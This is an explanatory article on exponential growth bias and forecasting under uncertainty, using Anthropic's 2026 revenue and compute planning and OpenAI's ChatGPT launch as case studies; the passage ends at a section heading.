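# Why AI company leaders may misjudge rapid change, and how forecasters correct for it

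## Why steady growth can feel sudden

Leaders of artificial intelligence (AI) companies often describe progress in their field as a smooth trend, in which a quantity grows by a roughly constant factor in each period. Some of them also say that the results surprise them when they come. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said both within a minute in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, a Bloomberg interview from June 2026. He told the interviewer, Emily Chang, that throughout his career he had watched a "smooth exponential" along which nothing seems to happen for a long time, then small things happen, "and then zoom, it goes crazy". He had expected from a graph that Anthropic would lead all AI companies in revenue and valuation at about that time, and he said that it now did. Although the trend itself had not surprised him, the events did because they came with so much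 more "detail and color".

Amodei told this story after the fact and pointed to no dated record of his forecast, so it is weak evidence that he forecasts well. But it accurately describes how growth by a constant factor looks from the inside, as some simple arithmetic shows.

### Growth by a constant factor

On an ordinary graph, a quantity that gains the same amount every year (10, 20, 30, 40) makes a straight line, while one that grows by the same factor every year (10, 20, 40, 80) makes a curve that keeps getting steeper. The time the second quantity takes to double, called its doubling time, stays the same however large it gets. The doubling time in years is the logarithm of 2 divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so something that grows tenfold a year doubles every 3.6 months, and something that grows threefold a year doubles every 7.6 months. On a logarithmic scale,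 equal distances stand for equal factors, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100, and growth by a constant factor makes a straight line.

Suppose that a young firm has 1% of a rival's revenue. The firm grows tenfold a year and the rival threefold. With the rival's starting revenue set at 100, the two develop like this:

| Years passed | Firm's revenue | Rival's revenue | Firm as a share of rival | Rival as a multiple of firm |
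| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 1% | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 300 | 3.3% | 30 |
| 2 | 100 | 900 | 11% | 9 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 2,700 | 37% | 2.7 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 8,100 | 123% | 0.81 |

Both growth rates stay constant, so the firm's revenue as a percentage of its rival's multiplies by ten thirds each year. That figure rises by about 2 percentage points in the first year and 86 in the fourth, and the firm overtakes its rival about ten months into the fourth year. Someone who looks after two years sees a company one ninth the size of its rival and may reasonably think it harmless, although on a logarithmic scale the firm has already covered more than half the distance to overtaking its rival.

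Most of the growth in any quantity that grows this way is recent. If it grows tenfold a year, nine tenths of its present size was added in the past year. This is also why the curve has no real point of take-off. Where it seems to bend on an ordinary graph depends on how high the vertical axis reaches. If you draw only the first two years of the example, on an axis that stops at 11%, the curve seems to shoot up there too. One moment matters more than another because the quantity crosses some threshold outside the curve, such as a rival's revenue or the skill of a human professional. People notice the crossing but mostly miss the growth that led up to it.

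Small errors in the growth factor also compound. Had the firm grown eightfold a year, it would have reached only 51% of its rival's size after four years. A careful forecaster therefore states her uncertainty. Suppose she thinks the firm's yearly growth is equally likely to be above or below tenfold, and 80% likely to be between sixfold and fifteenfold, while the rival grows threefold. Her median forecast is then that the firm will overtake its rival in 3.8 years, meaning that she thinks it equally likely to happen before or after that point. Her 80% interval, the range she thinks is 80% likely to contain the outcome, is 2.9 to 6.6 years. For a group of forecasters, the median forecast is the middle one of their answers. Calibration is how well stated confidence matches results. Across many forecasts, a well-calibrated person's 80% intervals contain the outcome 80% of the time.

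Researchers plot AI models' time horizons on a logarithmic scale. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. For example, a model with a one-hour time horizon at a 50% success rate completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

### Experiments on exponential growth bias

People are bad at extending exponential curves by feel. *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) gives the usual definition of this error: "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively". The experiments date back to 1975, when Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people five yearly values of a growing index and asked what it would be five years later. One series was 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, for which the correct answer was 22,026. Nine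 in ten participants gave less than half the correct value.

Two years later, Timmers and Wagenaar restated that result as a formula in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*. If the true series is *y* = e^(*bx*), people answer as if it were *y* = (αe^(β*b*))^*x*. Here β is the proportion of the exponent that a person takes into account, and α is a general readiness to name large numbers, usually close to 1. For most participants, β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. With α at 1, a typical reader of the numbers in the series above would multiply by 1.22 a year instead of the true 2.72, and arrive at about 400. A typical reader of the graph would arrive at about 180.

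Wagenaar and Timmers pointed out in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (1978) that people who worked forward one year at a time applied the same multiplier at every step. Their rule was right, but their growth factor was far too small, so "linearize" is a slightly loose word for the mistake.

In the same article, Wagenaar and Timmers showed 128 psychology students in Leiden the same period of growth as three, five or seven data points. More points made the students' estimates worse. Estimates from three points were too low, and estimates from seven were only about a third as high. This is probably because people judge growth by the differences between neighbouring values, which are smaller when the points are closer together. An employee who sees new figures every week may therefore underestimate growth more than an outsider who looks once a year.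 The comparison is loose, however, because the students had twenty seconds for each problem, while a company's employees can calculate growth with a spreadsheet.

Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, called the founding study "seriously flawed" and took the case as a reminder that experienced researchers also underestimate exponential dynamics. But other evidence supports the study's finding. Later experiments with different materials found errors in the same direction. Stango and Zinman measured the bias using answers to an interest-rate question in American surveys from 1977 and 1983, and found that households with a larger bias borrowed more and saved less.

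*Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, a protocol for a systematic review, cites research finding that advanced mathematical education does not reliably prevent exponential growth bias. Amodei's description of his working life may show a trace of this bias. In the Bloomberg interview, he compared it to sleeping on an accelerating spaceship and waking to find that two days have passed on Earth, then three the next night, then four. That sequence adds one day each night, but under constant acceleration the number of days would soon grow by a nearly constant factor. He was improvising, so the image is weak evidence of the bias.

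### What reduces the error

How growth is presented strongly affects how well people predict it. Timmers and Wagenaar inverted the series, so that 35 students in Utrecht saw falling numbers instead of rising ones. For example, a rising price level can be shown as the amount of petrol a dollar buys. The median student now took more than half of the exponent into account, and the best quarter predicted correctly. The last column of the table above inverts the figures for the two firms in the same way. A rival that is 100 times as large, then 30 times, then 9 times, looks in trouble from the first year on, while the same figures written as 1%, 3.3% and 11% look like a small firm staying small.

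During the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups tested logarithmic scales. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021) showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of an imaginary epidemic and asked them to estimate the number of cases on day 30. Estimates were much more accurate on a logarithmic scale, and were close to correct on that scale when cases grew by an average of 31% a day. They were least accurate on an ordinary scale that left room for a much larger outbreak, which made the early growth look almost flat. Growth at the firm with 1% of its rival's revenue would look similarly flat if both firms were charted on an ordinary scale.

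A logarithmic scale can make it harder to see how much something has grown. *Is my visualization better than yours?* (Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues, 2023) tested 95 students in Vilnius on logarithmic and ordinary graphs. When asked which of two countries a third would come to resemble, 96% answered correctly with the logarithmic graph and 60% with the ordinary one. When asked in which of two periods cases had risen more, 42% answered correctly with the logarithmic graph and 95% with the ordinary one. Many mistook equal distances on the page for equal numbers of cases. This may explain part of Amodei's experience. On a logarithmic chart, the final rise from 37% to 123% looks as big as the first one from 1% to 3.3%, so a person can read off the date of the overtaking without sensing how large the change is.

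People also judge growth more accurately when it is described by its doubling time. *Intuition and exponential growth* reports an experiment in which one group learned that infections grew by 26% a day and another that they doubled every three days, which is nearly the same speed. The correct answer was close to a million cases in both groups. The median answer was 15,000 in the first group and 256,000 in the second, and the proportion of people who showed the bias fell from 90% to 67%. Even with doubling times, the median answer was too low by a factor of four. Participants found it harder still to judge what slowing the spread from 26% to 9% a day would achieve, and 94% of those who worked with growth rates showed the bias. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* reports that about two thirds of the people in a comparable group contradicted themselves,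 because they estimated the effect of a slowdown as smaller than the difference between their own forecasts for faster and slower growth.

Teaching people about exponential growth has had mixed results. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues found that a short lesson reduced errors with both kinds of graph. Computer science students had done no better than language students before the lesson, but they learned more from it. In the earlier studies they review, a simple explanation of the bias sometimes helped and sometimes failed. Step-by-step calculation did help in the experiments that Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) report in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, a replication with students, explains that Lammers's participants were given the doubling time and then worked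 towards the final number through intermediate steps. Going year by year had made no difference in Wagenaar's experiments, probably because his participants had to guess the growth factor and repeated a bad guess, whereas Lammers's participants had the right factor.

### Three different failures

People caught out by rapid change may have forecast it wrongly, or forecast it correctly but failed to act. They may also have forecast it correctly, and perhaps prepared, but still be shocked when it arrives. These problems need different remedies, and leaders tend to confuse them when recalling what happened.

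Even people who read a growth curve correctly can make wrong forecasts, because they expect it to flatten too soon. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, told CNBC TV that the team had believed every year that the pace could not last, and that every year it had, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic President Daniela Amodei says "the exponential continues until it doesn't"*. They seem to have understood how fast the trend was rising but expected it to slow. That expectation is generally sensible, because nothing grows by a constant factor for ever, but it can be wrong for many years in a row. She added that continued growth is not guaranteed, and that even if models keep improving, slow procurement and the difficulty of changing how companies work could limit their use. Dario Amodei is also cautious about the trend in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on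 the risks of AI. He describes a "smooth, unyielding increase" in what AI systems can do beneath the swings of public mood, but writes that its continuation "is not certain".

The early pandemic is the standard example of a forecast that did not lead to timely action. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, used it in a lecture at Oxford in May 2026, where he said that societies had acted too late in the face of exponential growth. But Lammers and colleagues found that many people had never made the right forecast. They saw the spread as roughly linear, and correcting that raised their support for social distancing. Inaction can also be deliberate. Amodei has explained that Anthropic spends more cautiously than its larger competitors because even a slight miscalculation could sink the company, Fortune (2026) reported. A company that holds back for that reason is protecting itself in case its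 forecast is wrong, so outsiders cannot tell from its spending alone whether its leaders believed the forecast.

Clark's lecture in *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026) also describes his own surprise at AI progress, though he had good reason to be ready for it. He feels "vertigo" when he looks at a graph that combines more than 40 tests of AI models, because he knows something of what lies behind the scores. He went on paternity leave in November 2025 and came back in late February 2026. While he was away, Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. He had used it at home and knew that it was good, but he "hadn't intuited" its effect on the office, where some colleagues had stopped writing code altogether and now spent their time directing the model and checking its work. A rising score on a graph does not specify a change of that kind. It is therefore hard to call his forecast wrong, since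 it did not cover how his colleagues would work.

Amodei was surprised in more than one way. He says he foresaw Anthropic's place among AI companies and roughly when it would get there, but that the experience still startled him. In the same interview, he said that revenue in the first quarter of 2026 grew much faster than the company had planned for, which was an ordinary forecasting error. Working out how much of his surprise came from the experience and how much from the error requires a forecast with a number and a date, written down beforehand.

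## Anthropic's plan for tenfold growth in 2026

Anthropic's orders for computing capacity come close to such a record. An AI company needs vast numbers of specialised chips, which the industry calls compute, to train and run its models, and it has to order them long before it knows how many customers it will have. Each order therefore depends on a guess about future revenue, and the company loses money if the guess is too high or too low.

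In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, asked Amodei why Anthropic was not buying far more compute. Amodei expected AI systems equal to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within a few years, and Patel thought anyone who believed this should want trillions of dollars' worth. Amodei answered that data centres take a year or two to build and reserve, so he was already deciding how much compute to have in 2027. If revenue kept growing tenfold a year, he said, it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027, and he could order $1 trillion of compute a year to match. But after such an order, Anthropic would go bankrupt if revenue reached only $800 billion, if the growth came a year late, or if revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold.

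The shortfall in his example is $200 billion a year. Even at the end of September 2026, Anthropic held only $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

Amodei was less sure of the revenue than of the technology. Fortune quoted him as saying that trillions in revenue might come one year after the technical breakthrough, or two, or at a stretch five. Amazon planned $200 billion of capital investment in 2026 and Alphabet up to $185 billion, while Anthropic had announced a $50 billion programme of American data centres in November 2025. Amodei still told Patel that Anthropic was buying about as much compute as the biggest players. He said the amount would cover "pretty strong upside worlds", but not "the full 10x a year".

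### What the company expected

Amodei has since said that Anthropic planned for tenfold growth in 2026, but earlier statements do not fully match this. In December 2025, The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025) reported that Anthropic expected its run rate, meaning its recent revenue scaled up to a full year, to more than double in 2026, and perhaps nearly triple, to around $26 billion. In February 2026, Amodei told Patel that he would guess the tenfold pattern "bends somewhat this year", and the compute he had bought was too little for tenfold growth.

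Anthropic projected at most threefold growth, its chief executive guessed less than tenfold, and a later account described a tenfold plan. All three figures could have been given honestly. Companies often give investors figures they are confident of beating, so $26 billion may have been closer to a minimum than to a median forecast. But the tenfold plan is known mainly from what Amodei recalled after revenue had already exceeded it.

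He has a better record on the race with OpenAI. According to Fortune (2026), he said in December 2025 that it was "maybe even the most likely world" that Anthropic's revenue would pass OpenAI's within a year. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* put OpenAI's run rate near $50 billion in October 2026, below Anthropic's, although press estimates for OpenAI vary. He gave no dated forecast like the December one in the Bloomberg interview.

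### How revenue grew

The following run rates come from company statements and press reports. Amodei gave the earliest figure in the February interview. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* gives the figures for the end of 2025 and late May, and Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* gives the one for February. The October figure is an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported in Business Standard's *Anthropic's revenue rises 45% to $16.8 billion in Q3 ahead of IPO*. The April and July figures come from press reports and are rougher.

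| Date | Run rate |
| --- | --- |
| Start of 2025 | about $1 billion |
| End of 2025 | $9 billion |
| February 2026 | $14 billion |
| Early April 2026 | over $30 billion |
| Late May 2026 | $47 billion |
| End of July 2026 | over $65 billion |
| October 2026 | about $74 billion |

Growing tenfold in a year requires growing 1.78-fold each quarter. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's run rate more than tripled. Tripling every quarter would multiply it by 81 in a year, which is where Amodei's figure of about 80-fold annualised growth comes from. Between early April and the end of July, the run rate rose from over $30 billion to over $65 billion, a pace of about elevenfold a year, so average growth had fallen back close to the plan. Most of that rise came early, and from late May to the end of July the pace was only about sixfold a year.

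A run rate is a company's own extrapolation, which outsiders can't check. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* reports that Anthropic left its run rate blank in the prospectus it filed for its public share sale on 26 October 2026. The prospectus does give annual revenue, which Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* lists as $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4,585 million in 2025. Revenue therefore grew 9.4-fold and then 11.9-fold. Auditors check annual figures like these, but normally not quarterly ones.

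An amended filing on 2 November added the third quarter. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* and ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026) give enough figures to work out the remaining quarters by subtraction. The last column below starts from the final quarter of 2025 and applies growth of exactly tenfold a year.

| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Annualised growth | Revenue at tenfold a year |
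| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q4 2025 | $2.04 billion | 1.48-fold | 4.7-fold | $2.04 billion |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73 billion | 2.32-fold | 29-fold | $3.63 billion |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56 billion | 2.44-fold | 36-fold | $6.45 billion |
| Q3 2026 | $16.96 billion | 1.47-fold | 4.6-fold | $11.47 billion |

First-quarter growth was 29-fold annualised by this measure, against 80-fold by the run rate. Both figures can be right, because quarterly revenue adds up three months of sales, so a surge in March raises the first quarter's total a little and the second quarter's a lot. The two series agree well where they overlap. Four times second-quarter revenue is $46 billion, and the company gave a run rate of $47 billion in late May.

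Annualising makes the miss look much larger than it was. The run rate tripled in the first quarter, when the plan implied 1.78-fold growth, so at the end of March it was about 1.7 times as high as planned. Annualising raises that 1.7 to the fourth power, which produces the factor of eight between 80-fold growth and the planned tenfold. Quarterly revenue was furthest above plan in the second quarter, when it was 1.8 times what tenfold growth would have given.

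Growth then fell well below the plan. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that price cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. With that money added back, revenue would have grown 1.52-fold, still short of the 1.78-fold quarterly growth needed for a tenfold increase over the year. According to Business Standard, some large customers, including Meta and Microsoft, were also using more of their own AI tools.

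Whether Anthropic grows tenfold in 2026 depends on the measure. Its 2026 revenue will be ten times that of 2025 if the fourth quarter brings in $12.6 billion, which is less than the third quarter did. A tenfold run rate would be $90 billion at the end of December. Business Standard reported that the company expected $110 billion, according to a person who attended its investor day in October. One gambler who bet against a tenfold rise in the run rate had expected to lose, but after the third-quarter figures he put his chance of winning at about 30%, in a remark that thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

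Anthropic forecasts revenue well over short horizons. According to Augment, citing the Wall Street Journal, the company projected $10.9 billion in revenue and $559 million in operating profit for the second quarter. Actual revenue was 6% higher, and operating profit was $974 million. Profit is harder to predict because it is a small difference between two large numbers.

### Revenue and compute grew at different speeds

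Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, while its spending on compute was 3.8 times as high. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reported that compute spending rose from $2.33 billion to $8.95 billion. Revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic linked this to having bought capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so in early 2026 it was using capacity ordered in late 2024 and early 2025.

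This caused the strain on the service. Anthropic wrote in the filing that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment" in which customers wanted more than it could supply. Its revenue is therefore an imperfect measure of demand, because it leaves out what Anthropic could have sold with more compute. Part of the slowdown in the third quarter may reflect a shortage of compute and part may reflect weaker demand, but revenue alone isn't enough to separate the two.

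However, Tom's Hardware estimates that serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026, down from at most 44% a year earlier. The rest went mainly on training, research and the company's own use of its models. Spending on these uses rose about fivefold from a year earlier, although Amodei had told Patel in February that unexpectedly high demand squeezes research. Anthropic does not disclose how it divides its compute, but it probably could have served more customers by doing less research.

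Instead, Anthropic bought more compute. In May 2026 it agreed to rent compute from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to the research site inter.capital. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* reported that further deals by October raised the possible total to $120.5 billion. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter and, subtracting from the nine-month figures, about $9.8 billion in the third. That 1.75-fold rise in three months is close to tenfold a year, the planned pace of growth, and it came just as revenue growth fell below that pace.

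Anthropic's capacity grew less than its spending because it paid higher prices for its late purchases. It told investors that compute on short-term contracts "currently costs significantly more" than compute on multi-year ones, according to Nolan. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that the company spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, about half of its compute bill. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million, partly because of a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. Excluding such charges and stock-based pay, its operating margin fell from 19% to 15%. That drop is equivalent to about $700 million of third-quarter revenue, which is a tolerable price for having ordered too little compute.

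### Why a plan is not a forecast

A plan for how much to buy differs from a forecast of how much customers are likely to want, because the best amount also depends on the costs of buying too much or too little. Operations researchers call this choice the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must decide in the morning how many newspapers to stock.

Let *Cu* be the cost of having one unit too few and *Co* the cost of having one unit too many. Let *F*(*q*) be the probability that demand turns out to be *q* or less. Someone who has already ordered *q* units and is considering one more will need it with probability 1 − *F*(*q*) and waste it with probability *F*(*q*). The extra unit is worth ordering as long as *Cu* × (1 − *F*(*q*)) is larger than *Co* × *F*(*q*). The two sides become equal when

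*F*(*q*) = *Cu* / (*Cu* + *Co*),

and that is the point to stop. If a surplus unit costs four times as much as a missing one, the fraction is 1/5. The best order is then the 20th percentile of expected demand, the amount that demand has only a 20% chance of falling short of.

Take a planner whose median forecast is tenfold growth and whose 80% interval runs from fourfold to 25-fold, spread evenly around tenfold on a logarithmic scale. Depending on the costs, she should buy for quite different amounts of growth:

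| Cost of a surplus unit relative to a missing one | Percentile to buy | Growth to buy for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four times | 20th | 5.5-fold |
| Twice | 33rd | 7.3-fold |
| Equal | 50th | 10-fold |
| Half | 67th | 13.6-fold |
| A quarter | 80th | 18-fold |

Her forecast is the same in every row, so a company's orders alone are not enough to infer what it expected. If a surplus unit costs four times as much as a missing one, and the company is as uncertain as this planner, an order for tenfold growth implies a median forecast of 18-fold growth.

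The filing allows a rough estimate of the real costs. If unused compute is worth nothing, a surplus unit costs what Anthropic paid for it, and a missing unit costs the profit it would have earned. *Cu* / (*Cu* + *Co*) then equals the profit margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers. Tom's Hardware puts this margin at 12% in the first half of 2025 and 85% in the first half of 2026. By this rule, Anthropic should have bought enough compute to meet the 12th percentile of demand at the earlier margin and the 85th at the later one.

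Caution was therefore the right policy when Anthropic was ordering compute for early 2026, but it had become the wrong one by the time the customers arrived. This estimate is crude, partly because scarcity probably helped raise the margin, and more capacity would have lowered it. Contracts also last for years. If a surplus unit sat idle through a five-year contract while a missing one cost only a single year's profit, the 2026 margin would imply a target of about the 54th percentile. However, researchers can use spare compute, so a surplus unit is rarely a total loss.

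Bankruptcy is a bigger problem for the simple rule, which assumes that every surplus unit costs the same. A company can absorb the first few billion dollars of unused compute, but it goes bankrupt if the losses exhaust its cash. This risk makes the best order smaller, especially when the order is large compared with the company's reserves. Amodei's fear of ruin is therefore a good reason not to order a trillion dollars of compute, but a weaker reason not to order a few billion dollars more.

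### Was planning for more growth irrational?

Amodei has defended the plan by arguing, correctly, that planning for 80-fold growth would have been irrational. Growing 80-fold from $9 billion would have meant a run rate of $720 billion at the end of 2026, more than six times what the company now expects. Buying enough compute for that much growth would have ruined any company by the autumn.

Anthropic only needed to be ready for revenue 1.7 or 1.8 times as high as planned for a few months, not for 80-fold growth. It spent $2.38 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026, so serving 80% more of them at the same cost per customer would have taken another $1.9 billion. That is a small sum for a company that had over $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June.

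Amodei's defence is stronger if it rests on timing. Anthropic had to place its compute orders 12 to 18 months ahead. In 2024 it had revenue of $386 million and an operating loss of almost $3 billion. An extra $1.9 billion of compute would have been about five times its annual revenue, at a time when it kept little or nothing of each dollar after the cost of serving its models. It was reasonable not to take that risk, whatever he thought about the trend.

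A forecast can be sound even if the outcome is bad, but its range should be wide enough to include what happened. The only published range, from December 2025, was from a doubling to nearly a tripling over the whole of 2026, and the run rate passed the top of it within about three months. If those figures were the company's honest range, it was much too narrow. Amodei allowed for more in conversation. Anthropic had told investors to expect profits only from 2028, but he told Patel in February that it could be profitable in 2026 if revenue grew fast enough, and it made an operating profit in the next quarter.

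Assuming smooth growth can make a forecaster's range for a single quarter too narrow. The planner in the example above gives growth over the year an 80% interval of fourfold to 25-fold. If she also assumes that growth will be the same in every quarter, she should give growth of at least threefold in the first quarter a chance of only about 1 in 600. If she lets each quarter vary independently, with the same range for the year, the chance is about 1 in 14, or 7%, which many companies would prepare for. So a forecaster can be right about the year and still have far too little capacity in March because she assumed steady growth.

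Failing to secure a cheap option on extra capacity, meaning a right but not a duty to buy more compute later, would be a different mistake, one of planning. Such an option changes the calculation above because a company that orders too little can top up at short notice, so it keeps the sale and pays only the price difference. If short-term compute costs half as much again as long-term compute, *Cu* is half of *Co* and the best long-term order drops to the 33rd percentile, so ordering cautiously and topping up later can be the better policy. Anthropic found $5.0 billion of short-term compute in a single quarter, which suggests that the market offered a fallback, but it signed with SpaceX only in May, months after revenue had begun to surge. It may have had no quicker source, or it may have waited too long to use one.

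The SpaceX deals are also imperfect as options. According to Cape Fear Advisors, either side can end the first deal on 90 days' notice from January 2027, and the second from March 2027 on the same terms. Anthropic can drop the capacity if demand falls, but SpaceX can also withdraw it while demand is high.

Anthropic's larger commitments are harder to scale back. By November 2026 they had reached $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. The Tech Portal put the part due within 12 months at $69.8 billion, slightly more than four times third-quarter revenue. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites a September Reuters report that about 80% of an earlier total of $518 billion could not be cancelled or fell due regardless of use. But customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's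 on the hook for billions in compute*.

Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives a slightly later total of $900.9 billion, with about half due through 2030. That half comes to a little over $100 billion a year, or one and a half times annualized third-quarter revenue. Revenue would match that yearly bill after about one more quarter of growth at the third quarter's rate, or after a little over a year at 10% a quarter. The company's revenue target for 2028 is $190 billion to $200 billion, according to PYMNTS, which would take less than twofold growth a year.

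## ChatGPT's launch and OpenAI's forecasts of its effects

Anthropic's rival OpenAI misjudged demand far more badly in November 2022. It then had about 300 employees and sold access to its AI models mainly to software developers. On 30 November it released ChatGPT, a free website where anyone could chat with one of its models, and called it a "low-key research preview". More than a million people used it within five days.

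### What OpenAI expected

Journalists have published two accounts of employees' guesses, before the launch, about how many people would use ChatGPT. The Atlantic, quoted in Willison (2023), reported that one employee remembered a betting pool on the number of users in the first week, in which the highest guess was 100,000. The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) describes a Slack poll in which most guesses were between 10,000 and 50,000. One person suggested a million, and colleagues replied that this was wildly optimistic.

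Most guesses in the Slack poll were therefore too low by a factor of 20 to 100. The two accounts may describe the same event, but they disagree about the highest guess. If someone did say a million, the range of guesses included the outcome, even though the median was far too low. If nobody went above 100,000, everyone was too low by at least a factor of ten. Neither account shows how well calibrated the employees were, because each employee gave a single number without a probability. Someone who guessed 30,000 may still have thought a million had a one-in-twenty chance.

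The company's leaders also expected little from the launch. *OpenAI's president had no idea ChatGPT would be such a hit* (Business Insider, 2023), citing the New York Times, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff the day before to expect "No more than one tweet thread with 5k likes". Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said on the podcast BG2Pod that the company had intended to wind the demo down after a month. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a smaller error, telling investors in January 2023 that he would have expected "one order of magnitude less of everything" (Kahn, 2023, *The inside story of ChatGPT*).

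Most of these people were speaking after the launch, when calling its success unexpected made a better story. The company's preparations are better evidence that it did not expect a million users. Turley told The Verge that he certainly would not have launched just before a holiday week if he had known what was coming. The servers crashed within hours. On a podcast published by OpenAI (2025), he recalled that the team then ran out of chips and database connections.

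After ChatGPT launched, Turley first thought the dashboard counting its users had broken. On the second day he put the numbers down to a local craze in Japan, and on the third he thought ChatGPT was going viral but would soon fade. He didn't believe it would change the world until the fourth day. Several weeks later, Altman told the office Christmas party that interest would die down, according to the podcast's host, Andrew Mayne, who was there. But MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) reported that ChatGPT had 100 million users in January by some estimates. The Verge more cautiously put the figure at over 30 million after two months.

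OpenAI's forecasts were still too low after it had real users to count. Documents that Kahn saw in January 2023 projected revenue of $200 million for that year and more than $1 billion for 2024. In December 2024, The Verge put ChatGPT's revenue at $4 billion. Like Anthropic's figures for investors, these projections may have been deliberately low, in which case OpenAI's actual expectations were off by less than a factor of four.

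### A model the company already knew

OpenAI's staff knew roughly what ChatGPT could do but were wrong about how people would respond to it. ChatGPT ran on a version of GPT-3.5, a model that had finished training in early 2022. John Schulman, the co-founder who led the project, told Heaven (2023), in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, that ChatGPT scored about the same as its predecessors on standard tests. His colleague Jan Leike said that developers had been able to use the same basic models for almost a year. OpenAI had trained the new version on conversations, which made it easier to use, and put it behind a simple chat window.

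However, standard tests did not measure everything that had improved. Liam Fedus, a scientist on the team, told Heaven that the conversational data had turned out to have a large positive effect. Schulman told Patel that the chat version was also better at identifying its own limits. Test scores alone would have shown a forecaster almost no change between a product for developers and one that the public loved.

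Familiarity made ChatGPT seem less impressive to the people who built it. Mark Chen, now OpenAI's chief research officer, said on the company's podcast that people who build models "so rapidly adapt to the capabilities" that they struggle to see them as a newcomer would. He recalled that Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, asked ChatGPT ten hard questions the night before the launch and found only about five of the answers acceptable. Some employees were also comparing ChatGPT with GPT-4, a more powerful model that had not been released. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and Schulman told Patel that people then "forgot about chat for a little while".

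The company also had sensible reasons for low expectations. Earlier chatbots had flopped, and Facebook had just withdrawn an AI system called Galactica because it generated false research. OpenAI had shown a chatbot at a Microsoft conference that year to almost no reaction. Altman recalled in Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’* that the wider world "didn't care" when OpenAI opened GPT-3 to developers in 2020. But the response to a tool for programmers was little evidence of how the public would respond to a free website.

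A trial with about 50 friends and relatives gave the team some evidence about ordinary users. Fedus remembered that about 10% of them used ChatGPT every day. His colleague Christina Kim said that two testers, both company founders, talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. Brockman remembered that the testers were unsure what to talk about, while Schulman remembered positive impressions. Even if the testers had been a random sample of the public, five daily users out of 50 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 21%.

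The trial was also a poor guide for the office bets because it measured how many invited people came back, while the bets were about how many uninvited people would try ChatGPT. Many of them came because users posted so many screenshots of their conversations on Twitter. When users bring in other users, small errors in the assumed growth rate compound. If the daily growth factor is 1.8 times what someone assumed, their forecast will be too low by a factor of about 19 after five days.

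Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has given a similar explanation for why his company did not release a chatbot first. According to Financial Express, he told the journalist Cleo Abram that DeepMind had comparable systems, but its researchers were "so close to it" that they saw the flaws and did not realise people would find uses for a model that made things up. He added that DeepMind had expected to need one to three more breakthroughs before AI could handle language and abstract concepts so well, which was an error about what AI could do. Hassabis has also said that he would have kept AI in the laboratory for longer if he could, so DeepMind's failure to release a chatbot is only partly evidence that it misread the public.

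Outsiders missed the opportunity as well. Schulman told Patel that, with considerable work, another company could have come fairly close to ChatGPT using models that OpenAI already offered. None of the developers with access made a comparably popular product, even though they hadn't spent years getting used to the models inside OpenAI, so being an insider explains only part of why people missed the opportunity. Outsiders also had no chance to beat the guesses of OpenAI's staff, because the company hadn't announced the product.

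### The opposite error

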